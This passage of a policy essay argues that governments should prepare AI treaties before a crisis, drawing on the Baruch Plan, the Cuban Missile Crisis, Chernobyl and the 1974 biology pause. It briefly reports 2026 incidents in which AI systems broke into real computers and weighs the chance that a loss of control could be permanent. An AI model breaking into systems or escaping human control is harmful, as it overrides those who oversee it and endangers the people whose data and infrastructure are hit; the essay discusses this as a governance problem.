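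Fear doesn't always produce an agreement. The destruction of Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. The AI incidents of 2026 have already had some political effect. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had broken into real computers. One of them was Australia's Anthony Albanese, whose government had just disclosed the Medicare breach. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out that the United States and China did not join them.

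The stronger reply is that the first real AI crisis may be impossible to undo. The American and Soviet governments could learn from the Cuban Missile Crisis because both survived it. If the first serious loss of control had a one-in-five chance of being permanent, a plan to wait for it and then negotiate would fail at least one time in five, however good the treaty would have been. Even a crisis that people survived might leave too little time. The 1986 convention came five months after Chernobyl and only required governments to share information. An open-weight model also took about five months to match Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

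Governments can prepare for a crisis without counting on one. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they could finish a treaty quickly in 1963 once their leaders wanted it. Officials could now draft rules for declaring AI training runs and try out inspections at a few data centers, even if no government is ready to accept binding limits. In 1974 biologists went further and paused some experiments before anyone had been hurt. A comparable pause in AI would cost companies billions of dollars, so governments would probably have to order it, on evidence that many people still dispute.
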